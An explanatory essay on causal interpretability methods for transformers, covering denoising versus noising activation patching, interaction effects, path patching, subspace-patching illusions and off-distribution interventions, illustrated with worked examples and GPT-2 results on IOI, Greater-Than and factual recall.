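Researchers were trying to attribute effects to single routes before transformers existed. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) studies path-specific effects, which are the effects a cause has along chosen routes while every other route carries what it would have carried without the cause.

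Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Answering this requires two values for pneumonia at once, the value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value without AZT to determine antibiotic use.

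Avin and colleagues call such a variable a "recanting witness" because it behaves as if the patient had taken the drug along one route but not along another, like a witness who changes their story. The problem arises wherever a route from the cause reaches a variable and then splits into one route the researcher wants to include and another they want to exclude. Headaches don't cause this problem because they affect survival only through painkillers.

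Experiments on patients generally can't measure an effect of this kind. Suppose a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. The drug might cause pneumonia in a third of patients and make no difference to the rest, or it might cause pneumonia in two thirds and prevent it in the remaining third. Every trial would give the same rates in both cases, but the path-specific effect could differ. The proof by Avin and colleagues uses a pair of models like these.

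Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that every component in a transformer has a recanting witness, which is the residual stream just before it. The component reads the stream, and the stream's contents also continue past the component to later layers. In a denoising run, the route through the component carries information from the clean prompt, while the route around it carries information from the corrupted prompt.

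A researcher can run a network on both prompts and compute any path-specific effect exactly, so networks don't have the measurement problem that patients do. But the effect of one route is still ambiguous, because it depends on the values on the other routes, which could come from either prompt. In a linear model the choice of prompt makes no difference, and Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception to their result.

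The patch did change the output, but a researcher errs by crediting the component alone with a change that it produces only together with its bypass. This error differs from confounding, in which a common cause can make a component look influential when it has no influence.

### What denoising and noising each measure

Write Y(b, m) for the metric when the bypass carries prompt b and the component carries prompt m, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The clean run gives Y(1, 1) and the corrupted run gives Y(0, 0). Denoising gives Y(0, 1), because only the component is clean, and noising gives Y(1, 0). The two effects are then:

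- denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

Both compare the same two values of the component. They differ in what the bypass carries. Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction effect:

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, and they prove that it equals the path-specific effect through the component with the bypass held at its corrupted values. Changing only the bypass gives the pure direct effect, Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). These three pieces add up to the total:

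total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

In the earlier example, the logit difference was 4.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run, 1.5 after denoising and 3.0 after noising. The pure indirect effect is 1.5 − (−1.0) = 2.5, and the pure direct effect is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0. The interaction is 4.0 − 3.0 − 1.5 + (−1.0) = −1.5, and the three sum to the total effect of 5.0. The negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt.

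Authors use the name "natural indirect effect" for both the denoising effect and the noising effect. If the clean prompt is the treatment, Pearl's definition gives the denoising effect, because it leaves the rest of the system untreated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow another convention from the causal inference literature, which uses the name for the noising effect and calls Pearl's quantity "pure". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a patch into the run on a reference prompt, which is noising if the reference prompt is clean. Readers therefore have to check which prompt the rest of the network was processing.

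The word "pure" can also mislead, because denoising measures the component's effect only while the bypass is corrupted. If a researcher swapped the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the old noising run would become the denoising run, and its effect, with the sign reversed, would become the "pure" one. The interaction would keep the same value.

### Three small cases

In each of these cases, M and B are 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, and the output is 0 when both are corrupted.

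| Rule for the output | Only M clean | Only B clean | Both clean | Denoising M | Noising M | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M AND B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| M + B + 2MB | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The AND and OR rules match the logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain why noising and denoising give different results. A clean component is necessary but not sufficient for the right answer under AND, and sufficient but not necessary under OR. The interaction effect quantifies the difference between the noising and denoising results, including in cases between these two extremes.

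The third rule is such a case. It is the same as the squaring layer, since (M + B)² equals M + B + 2MB when both variables are 0 or 1. Denoising the component restores a quarter of the output and noising it removes three quarters, so neither "sufficient" nor "necessary" describes the component well.

These cases also show why effects measured one at a time may not sum to the total effect. Under the third rule, noising M removes 3 units and noising B removes 3, which makes 6 when the total is 4. Noising counts the two shared units twice, once for each part. Denoising restores 1 unit for each part, which leaves out the shared units.

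### When interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in what the bypass delivers. Let Ψ be the function that later layers and the metric compute from the residual stream. Starting from the corrupted run, move the component a fraction s of the way to its clean value and the bypass a fraction t of the way:

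g(s, t) = Ψ(z₀ + s·δ_M + t·δ_B)

Here z₀ is the corrupted residual stream. With the bypass left corrupted (t = 0), moving the component all the way to its clean value changes g by the denoising effect. With the bypass clean (t = 1), the same move changes g by the noising effect. The gap between the two effects therefore depends on how the slope in the s direction changes as t increases. Adding up those changes gives

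interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over all values of s and t between 0 and 1. In the squaring example, both changes are 1 and the second derivative of z² is 2, so the interaction is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, as in the table. A bound follows:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ in the region)

The interaction is therefore zero if the change of prompt leaves the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add, as they do when Ψ is linear apart from a constant. The formula sets only an upper limit on the interaction, so prompts that produce similar activations limit its size, but prompts that produce distant activations don't guarantee a large interaction.

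The metric is part of Ψ, so it can create an interaction. In the earlier example, each of the two layers adds 2 to the logit difference regardless of what the other does. The layers therefore have no interaction when the metric is logit difference, but a large one when it is probability.

An accurate gradient-based estimate doesn't rule out interaction either. Under the rule M + B + 2MB, the output is linear in M for any fixed B, so attribution patching exactly recovers the denoising effect of 1 and the noising effect of 3. Its error depends on how the output curves as M changes with B fixed, whereas interaction depends on how the slope in M changes with B.

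When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from one prompt's values to the other's, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. They use the bound to explain why Vig and colleagues found little interaction among attention heads, since that experiment changed only "she" to "he".

Interaction is rare in networks built with Tracr, which researchers use to test patching methods. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. It stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or prompt pair in 99 of 129 such programs, so success on these programs is weak evidence that a method can handle interaction.

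### How far the two rankings disagree

To see how much interaction matters in trained models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its denoising effect and again by its noising effect. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They patched every head directly instead of estimating the effects from gradients.

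| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The starting year's last two digits become "01" | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.15 |
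| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | The starting year's last two digits become "01" | 0.10 |

Greater-Than is the earlier task about the years of a war. A gender-bias task fell in the middle, at 0.603 in GPT-2 small.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that agreement is higher when the two prompts are closer in meaning. The number of altered words is a poor guide to this, because the agreement and Greater-Than prompts each differ from their partners in one place. The bound depends on how far the activations move, which a researcher would have to measure.

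A low correlation across all heads could also be less serious than it looks. If most heads have almost no effect, their order is close to random, and it could lower the correlation even if both rankings agreed on the important heads. The IOI results rule out that reassuring explanation. These are average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompts:

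| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

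Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but its noising effect is about a ninth as large and ranks 12th. Head 9.6 ranks 2nd by denoising and 142nd by noising, and its effect changes sign between the two, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this name mover works against the right answer.

The heads that track the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring their signal in the corrupted run does little because the prompt no longer contains "Mary". Removing the signal from the clean run does considerable damage because the names are present and the name movers depend on the signal to select between them. This resembles the AND case, with the signal in the component and the names in the bypass.

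Each ranking therefore misses different parts of the circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked at the top 26 in each ranking. The top 26 by noising included all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, while the top 26 by denoising included only one of them, head 5.5, in 19th place. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

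Choosing more similar prompts can reduce the disagreement. In the IOI task, swapping the names reduces the interaction enough to bring the two rankings close together. But noising then ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranked 2nd with unrelated names. Agreement between the two rankings therefore doesn't show that a search has found every important head.

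The averages also hide differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than its average. With 1,000 pairs the averages are precise, but they are poor predictors of a head's effect on any one pair.

### Patching several components together

Researchers often use individual effects to choose a set of components and then patch the whole set. In that case the components can also interact with one another. For two components A and B, define the cross-interaction as

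cross-interaction = noising effect of A and B together − noising effect of A − noising effect of B

The cross-interaction between A and B equals the change in A's noising effect once B has been noised. Its sign is opposite to that of the interaction between a component and its bypass. If the answer requires both A and B, noising either one destroys it, noising the other as well does no further damage, and the cross-interaction is −1. If either is enough, only noising both does any damage, and the cross-interaction is +1.

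For larger sets, the joint effect is the sum of the individual effects plus a cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such subsets, so nobody can predict the joint effect from 26 separate measurements unless most of these interactions are negligible.

The parts of the measured effect that come from something besides the component are not negligible in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with values from the corrupted prompts, which lowered the logit difference by about 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and replacing all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

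The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so on balance they help. Noising them after the circuit has been noised raises the logit difference by 1.08, so in that case they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. Because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact, neither figure alone describes what they contribute.

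Cross-interactions between individual heads partly fit the published account of the circuit. The four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that supply their signal form 36 pairs, and all 36 have negative cross-interactions, as expected if the heads work in series. The strongest is −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5.

A positive value can mean that two components have overlapping functions. In the Greater-Than task, replacing the output of MLP layer 1 with its average over the corrupted prompts lowered the metric by 0.374, and doing the same to layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

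### Isolating a route with path patching

Ordinary patching lets a component's new value affect everything that comes later. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one connection at a time, from a sending component to a receiving one. For example, to test whether S-inhibition head 8.6 influences the query of name mover 9.9:

1. Run the model on the original prompt about John and Mary, and on a new prompt with three unrelated names. Store the activations from both.
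2. Run the original prompt again, but give head 8.6 its output from the new prompt. Hold every other head at its stored original output and let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute from this altered residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing held fixed. Overwrite only head 9.9's query with the recorded one, let the later computation follow, and measure the logit difference.

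Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route from head 8.6 to head 9.9 that runs through a third head. The remaining routes run along the residual stream, either directly or through MLP layers. Causal tracing used a similar technique when it froze the MLP outputs at the subject's last token.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first treated the final residual stream as the receiver and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 directly push the output toward the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 directly push it away. They then tested which heads influence the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. They repeated the step with the S-inhibition heads as receivers and found the duplicate token and induction heads.

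The result for head 9.6 helps to explain its negative noising effect in the later study. The head's direct effect on the output favors the correct name. When the whole head is replaced, the outputs of later heads can also change, and this apparently more than makes up for the loss. Path patching to the output holds those later heads fixed, so it measures only the direct effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe another ambiguity that path patching can resolve. Component A might influence the output only through component B, or it might influence the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these arrangements, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

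Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes. They rewrite the network so that each route has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream that runs past both:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route. Numbering the copies gives

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

We can test the claim that the route through both layers is unimportant by setting x₃ to a different input and leaving the other three copies alone. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. To test a broader hypothesis about which routes matter, we change the input to all the other routes at once. The change in output, relative to the change when every route receives the different input, shows how much the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

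They applied this to induction heads in a small attention-only model. The simplest account of these heads involves three routes, one for each of the head's inputs (query, key and value). Tested separately, the three parts explained 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1% of the heads' effect on the model's prediction error. When every other route into the heads was patched at once, the combined account explained only 28.2%. Adding routes in several rounds raised this to 73.5%. In the process, they found that one head also promotes words that have appeared before, whether or not the preceding word is the same as before.

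Path patching isolates a narrower route, but it doesn't remove interaction, so the route's effect still depends on what the other routes carry. In the formula above, x₂ and x₃ have separate routes, but f₁ still receives their sum. If f₁ squares that sum and f₀ leaves its input unchanged, switching x₃ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 3 when x₂ is 1 and by 1 when x₂ is 0.

The number of routes also grows quickly with the number of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and a route can go through or around each one, so there are about 16.8 million routes even before separating heads and tokens. Researchers therefore test routes they already suspect, or work backwards as Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues returned to ordinary patching to study the signals from S-inhibition heads, because path patching would have left out the later name movers' responses to earlier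 ones.

A hypothesis that passes the test may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behavior that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With five components, any three that agree determine the outcome, so a hypothesis that names only three explains the output perfectly but omits two with the same function. The test result also applies only to the kinds of prompts tested, and positive and negative errors can cancel if the researcher averages them before taking absolute values. *The Same But Different* (2024) describes path patching as the most widely accepted technique in the field but notes that, on its own, it only identifies which heads matter, so researchers need further experiments to find out what those heads do.

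### Reading interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure interaction and learn from it rather than eliminate it. Ranking heads by the denoising effect removes the interaction term but misses the heads that track the repeated name. Choosing very similar prompts shrinks the interaction term but misses the induction heads. Separating every interaction would require testing combinations of components, and current models have too many to test.

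Measuring a component's interaction with its bypass is cheap by comparison. Once the clean and corrupted runs are available, it takes one denoising run and one noising run per component. In the IOI circuit, the results formed three recognizable patterns:

- Name movers and most backup name movers had negative interactions. They contributed less when the rest of the model was processing the clean prompt.
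- Heads that track the repeated name had denoising effects near zero and positive interactions. They contributed only when the rest of the model could use their signal.
- Negative name movers had negative denoising effects and positive interactions. They did less harm when the rest of the model was processing the clean prompt.

The sign of an interaction alone doesn't identify a head's role. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions with the S-inhibition heads, but removing an S-inhibition head makes an induction head less helpful and a negative name mover less harmful. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halves the harm done by both negative name movers.

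A negative interaction doesn't prove that a head is a substitute for the name movers either. Four backup heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, but three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. (Wang and colleagues discovered the backups by disabling the name movers as a group.)

The patterns were also easier to interpret because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that when functions are spread across many components, interaction values will mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. They expect these values to narrow the search for important combinations, which researchers would still have to test.

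A large interaction is a clear reason to run further tests, but a small one is only weak evidence that they are unnecessary, because the bypass contains many components and a head's interactions with them can cancel. Backup head 11.2 has an interaction of only 0.002 with its bypass as a whole, so noising and denoising give almost the same effect, about −0.36, and the head appears harmful in both cases. Once the three name movers have been noised, however, its noising effect becomes +0.24, which means the head now helps.

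## States the network would not reach by itself

After a patch, a component's output comes from one prompt while the paths that bypass it carry information from another. Later layers therefore receive a mixture that may never occur otherwise. Researchers call such inputs or activations off-distribution. The resulting output shows what the network can be made to do, but it may be weak evidence of what the network does without a patch.

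A patched activation can be off-distribution even when both activations it combines are ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates, and the ordinary ones, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at a distance of about 1.41 from the origin.

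Patching one coordinate from one ordinary activation into another can produce a state outside the region that ordinary activations occupy. Among convex regions, only a box with sides parallel to the axes prevents this, because only there can each coordinate take any of its values regardless of the others. Ordinary activations are unlikely to fill such a box, so a researcher who patches single coordinates between enough pairs of activations should expect some unnatural states.

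### Patching a direction within an activation

A head or an MLP layer usually carries several pieces of information, and a researcher may want to patch one and leave the rest alone. Many researchers assume that a model stores each piece as the amount of activation along some direction. Subspace patching replaces the activation's value along one such direction, or a few. For a direction v of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

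patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where a and b are the component's activations on the two prompts. Everything at right angles to v keeps its value from B.

Researchers can't try every direction, so they often find one by training. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts the direction v until patching along it makes the model behave as if the property of interest had come from prompt A. This rewards any direction that produces the right output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a direction can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

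### A worked example in two dimensions

Their argument works in a very small network. The input x is either 1 or −1, and the network should output x. One component computes the pair (x, 0), while the bypass carries x itself. The last layer computes

output = x + 2 × (second number of the pair)

The component contributes nothing to the output in ordinary runs. Its first number varies with the input, but nothing downstream uses it, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second number would affect the output, but it is always 0 in these runs, which makes its direction dormant.

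We now patch from a prompt with x = −1 into one with x = 1 along v = (1, 1)/√2, the sum of the two directions scaled to length 1.

1. The activations are a = (−1, 0) and b = (1, 0).
2. Their values along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of −√2.
3. Multiplying this difference by v gives (−1, −1).
4. The patched activation is (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).
5. The output is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1.

This is the correct output for the other prompt, so v appears to carry x. But the second number is now −1, which no input produces. The disconnected direction supplied the difference between the prompts, and the dormant one supplied the effect on the output. Other patches between the same two prompts do nothing:

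| Patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First number only | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Second number only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Whole component | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Along the sum of the two directions | (0, −1) | −1 |

Replacing part of a component can therefore have an effect even when replacing the whole component has none. Replacing the whole also sets the second number to its ordinary value of 0, so the dormant direction stays inactive.

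Training tends to produce such mixtures. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch changes the dormant number by cos α · sin α times the difference between the prompts. The change is largest at 45°, where v mixes the two directions equally and the dormant number changes by half the difference.

Such states can't be detected from the size of the change to the activation either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along a single direction never moves the activation further than the full difference between the two prompts. In this example, the patch moves the activation by 1.41, while replacing the whole component moves it by 2.

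### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal to the name movers in layers 9 to 11 whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but it isn't part of the published circuit.

The researchers used DAS to find two directions at the last token, one among that layer's neurons and one in the residual stream just after it. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. The test prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the first two names.

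One test for telling a real case from an illusory one is to remove the disconnected part of the direction v and patch again. In GPT-2 small, the matrix that produces an MLP layer's output maps 3,072 neurons to 768 coordinates, so the neurons can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the output. These directions span the matrix's nullspace. The test splits v into the disconnected part, which lies in the nullspace, and a remainder at right angles to it, then patches along the remainder alone. If the effect mostly disappears, the disconnected part was supplying the variation between the prompts.

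For the residual stream, the researchers' stand-in for the nullspace was the set of directions that do not affect the name movers' queries. In the table, a reduction above 100% means the average preference moved past zero to the other name.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Prompts on which the preferred name changed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 8 MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
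| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses 71% of its effect in the test, and the residual-stream direction loses 9%. Patching all the MLP neurons slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name, so it is suspicious that patching a single direction among them has a large effect. The layer's output also barely depends on name order in ordinary runs, but depends on it strongly after the patch.

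In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on the neurons of a version of the layer with random weights, then added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the real layer's direction did. Because training can find such a direction among random weights, the direction can't be evidence of what the layer has learned. It seems to depend mainly on the layer's position between the heads that write the signal and those that read it.

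The direction in the residual stream has independent support. Among the attention heads the researchers examined, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along it depending on name order. They also computed a second direction from the gradient of the name movers' attention, without training it on the model's answers. Patching along this second direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5%.

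They then tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts that the model knows. For each pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in an MLP layer at the subject's last token. Patching along it often changed the answer to that of the other fact. The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part, and patching the full set of neurons had little effect. (Each of these patches has an equivalent small edit to the layer's weights, which matters for research on fact editing.)

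### How common the problem may be

Makelov and colleagues expect the same pattern wherever an MLP layer lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer's input matrix preserves most of its input, so some direction in its neuron activations will vary with the signal even if the layer doesn't use it. The output matrix can write in almost any direction of the residual stream, so activity along another direction could reproduce the signal.

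They checked the first half of this argument in GPT-2 small by fitting a linear model that uses MLP neuron activations to reconstruct the residual stream's value along random directions. The linear model explained 71% of the variance on average. But they demonstrated the full pattern only on the IOI task and factual recall, and presented the rest as an informal argument.

They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where nothing that earlier layers wrote at the same token can bypass the patch, and examining the mechanism as well as the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the first recommendation but chooses directions without considering the effect of patching them. It looks for groups of directions whose values depend on one another as little as possible. If their values are independent, combining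 values from two prompts should rarely create an unusual state.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

DAS's developers responded to an earlier version of the paper in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the label and describe these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. Geiger is also an author of the paper's final version.

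Their main technical objection is that the test can reject a correct direction. They treat all three numbers in the small network as one activation, (x, 0, x), whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the full direction raises the output from 1 to the correct value of 5, but the remainder raises it only to 1.8, which is 80% less of an effect.

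The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the remainder, whose length is only 0.45. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and after rescaling, the remainder gives 5. (Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the calculation shows no loss.)

This doesn't fully fix the test, because the remainder of the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after rescaling. When the three numbers are grouped together, both directions pass. The test rejects the illusory direction only when the true signal runs outside the patched component, as in the two-dimensional example. Makelov and colleagues describe this arrangement for MLP layers, but the result still depends on what a researcher counts as a component.

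Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They prefer this measure to the logit difference, which can halve without any change in behavior. For instance, the logit difference falls by about 50% when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

That example starts from nearly even odds, but the logit difference in the IOI experiment averages about 3.3. Reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds in favor of the right name from about 27:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads write and read the position signal, so a patch to one component will rarely change the answer by itself.

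The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. Makelov and colleagues also report that the illusion is strongest when the training set is small. Overfitting explains less of the IOI result, because they tested that direction on new names and a new template.

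The two groups largely agree on where the position signal is in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the expected answer on about 70% of prompts, compared with about 4% for patching in the MLP layer.

The two groups disagree about what a successful patch is evidence of. Wu and colleagues regard an unused route as part of the network's causal structure, worth knowing about even if no prompt activates it. They also argue that an activation has no uniquely correct set of axes. In other coordinates, the sum direction in the small network looks like an ordinary neuron that varies with the input and affects the output. Makelov and colleagues want a direction to describe the computation the network performs on its own inputs. That is the relevant standard for a researcher trying to find which component produces a behavior in ordinary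 use, and the experiment with random weights shows why meeting the weaker standard isn't enough.

### Measuring how far a patch strays

Grant and colleagues study more broadly how often interventions produce unnatural activations and when this matters. Their main measure is the Earth Mover's Distance, which pairs the points in one set with those in another so that the average distance between paired points is as small as possible, and reports that average. If the natural values are 0 and 2 and the patched values are 1 and 5, the best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 2 with 5. Those distances are 1 and 3, so the Earth Mover's Distance is 2. Comparing natural activations with one another gives a baseline.

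They measured three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- adding the average difference between two groups of activations
- replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features
- patching along directions found by a version of DAS

All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than the baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods. None of them replaces a component's whole activation with the one from another prompt, as ordinary activation patching does, so the measurements don't show how far that method moves activations from natural ones.

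### When straying matters

A departure from natural activations doesn't undermine a claim about the output if it has no effect on later layers. This happens when Wd = 0, where d is the departure from a natural activation h and W is the next weight matrix. Then W(h + d) = Wh, so later layers receive the same input. The departure may still undermine a claim about individual weights, because the terms summed in each entry of Wd can be nonzero even when they add up to zero.

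The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural activations but affect the output after an intervention. In one example from Grant and colleagues, three neurons take a four-coordinate activation as input, and the network outputs class A if any of them is active. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The third neuron is active only when the first two coordinates add up to more than the last two, which never happens on these four activations.

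The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the network output A. But the only active neuron is the third, which natural A inputs never activate. Adding the same difference to the second B activation also produces A, but through the first neuron, which one of the natural A inputs does activate. An experimenter who looks only at the output would consider the two interventions equally successful.

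Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In this example, doing so removes the effect in both cases, including the one that used an ordinary neuron. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't assign it to A either. Averages of natural states can be unnatural, so losing the effect after this correction doesn't prove there is a hidden pathway.

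A patch can also seem harmless in one context but have unwanted effects in another. In an extended version of the example, a context value pushes the network toward a third class, C. The unpatched network never chooses C while this value is below 1, but the patched network chooses it once the value exceeds 0.75. A test that used only values below 0.75 would miss this change.

*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library meant to automate the distinction. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags a patched activation that is more than 2 units from the mean, with distance scaled by the spread in each direction. It labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output.

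Both thresholds are doubtful. In a bell-shaped distribution with 768 dimensions, an ordinary activation is about 28 units from the mean, so a limit of 2 would flag almost everything. The size of the effect can't distinguish a hidden pathway from a normal one, since researchers patch components hoping to find large effects.

### Training the patch to stay close

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the directions. Suppose a patch should produce an activation that represents "first name repeated" while keeping everything else about the prompt. They collect natural activations that already have those properties, average them and penalize the patched activation for its distance from that average:

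total loss = loss on the model's answers + ε × distance penalty

The weight ε sets how much it matters that the patched activations are close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε brought them closer without reducing the patch's success rate.

Researchers trained directions in a small artificial classifier either on the answers alone or on the penalty alone. The Earth Mover's Distance along the relevant directions was 0.032 with the answers and 0.007 with the penalty, though both kinds of patch produced the expected answer more than 99% of the time. Directions trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in performance on those classes, which suggests that straying from states the network reaches by itself hurts performance in practice.

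The penalty requires labeled natural activations with the right combination of properties. For the language model, the existing data contained few of these, so Grant and colleagues had to generate them. The penalty also discourages both harmless and harmful departures from natural activations, and they say it reduces the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it.

### Whole components and parts of them

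Patching part of an activation risks combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Patching a whole head or MLP layer avoids this because the network computed the entire inserted activation on a real prompt, so its coordinates already occur together. A direction inside the component that is dormant on both prompts stays dormant.

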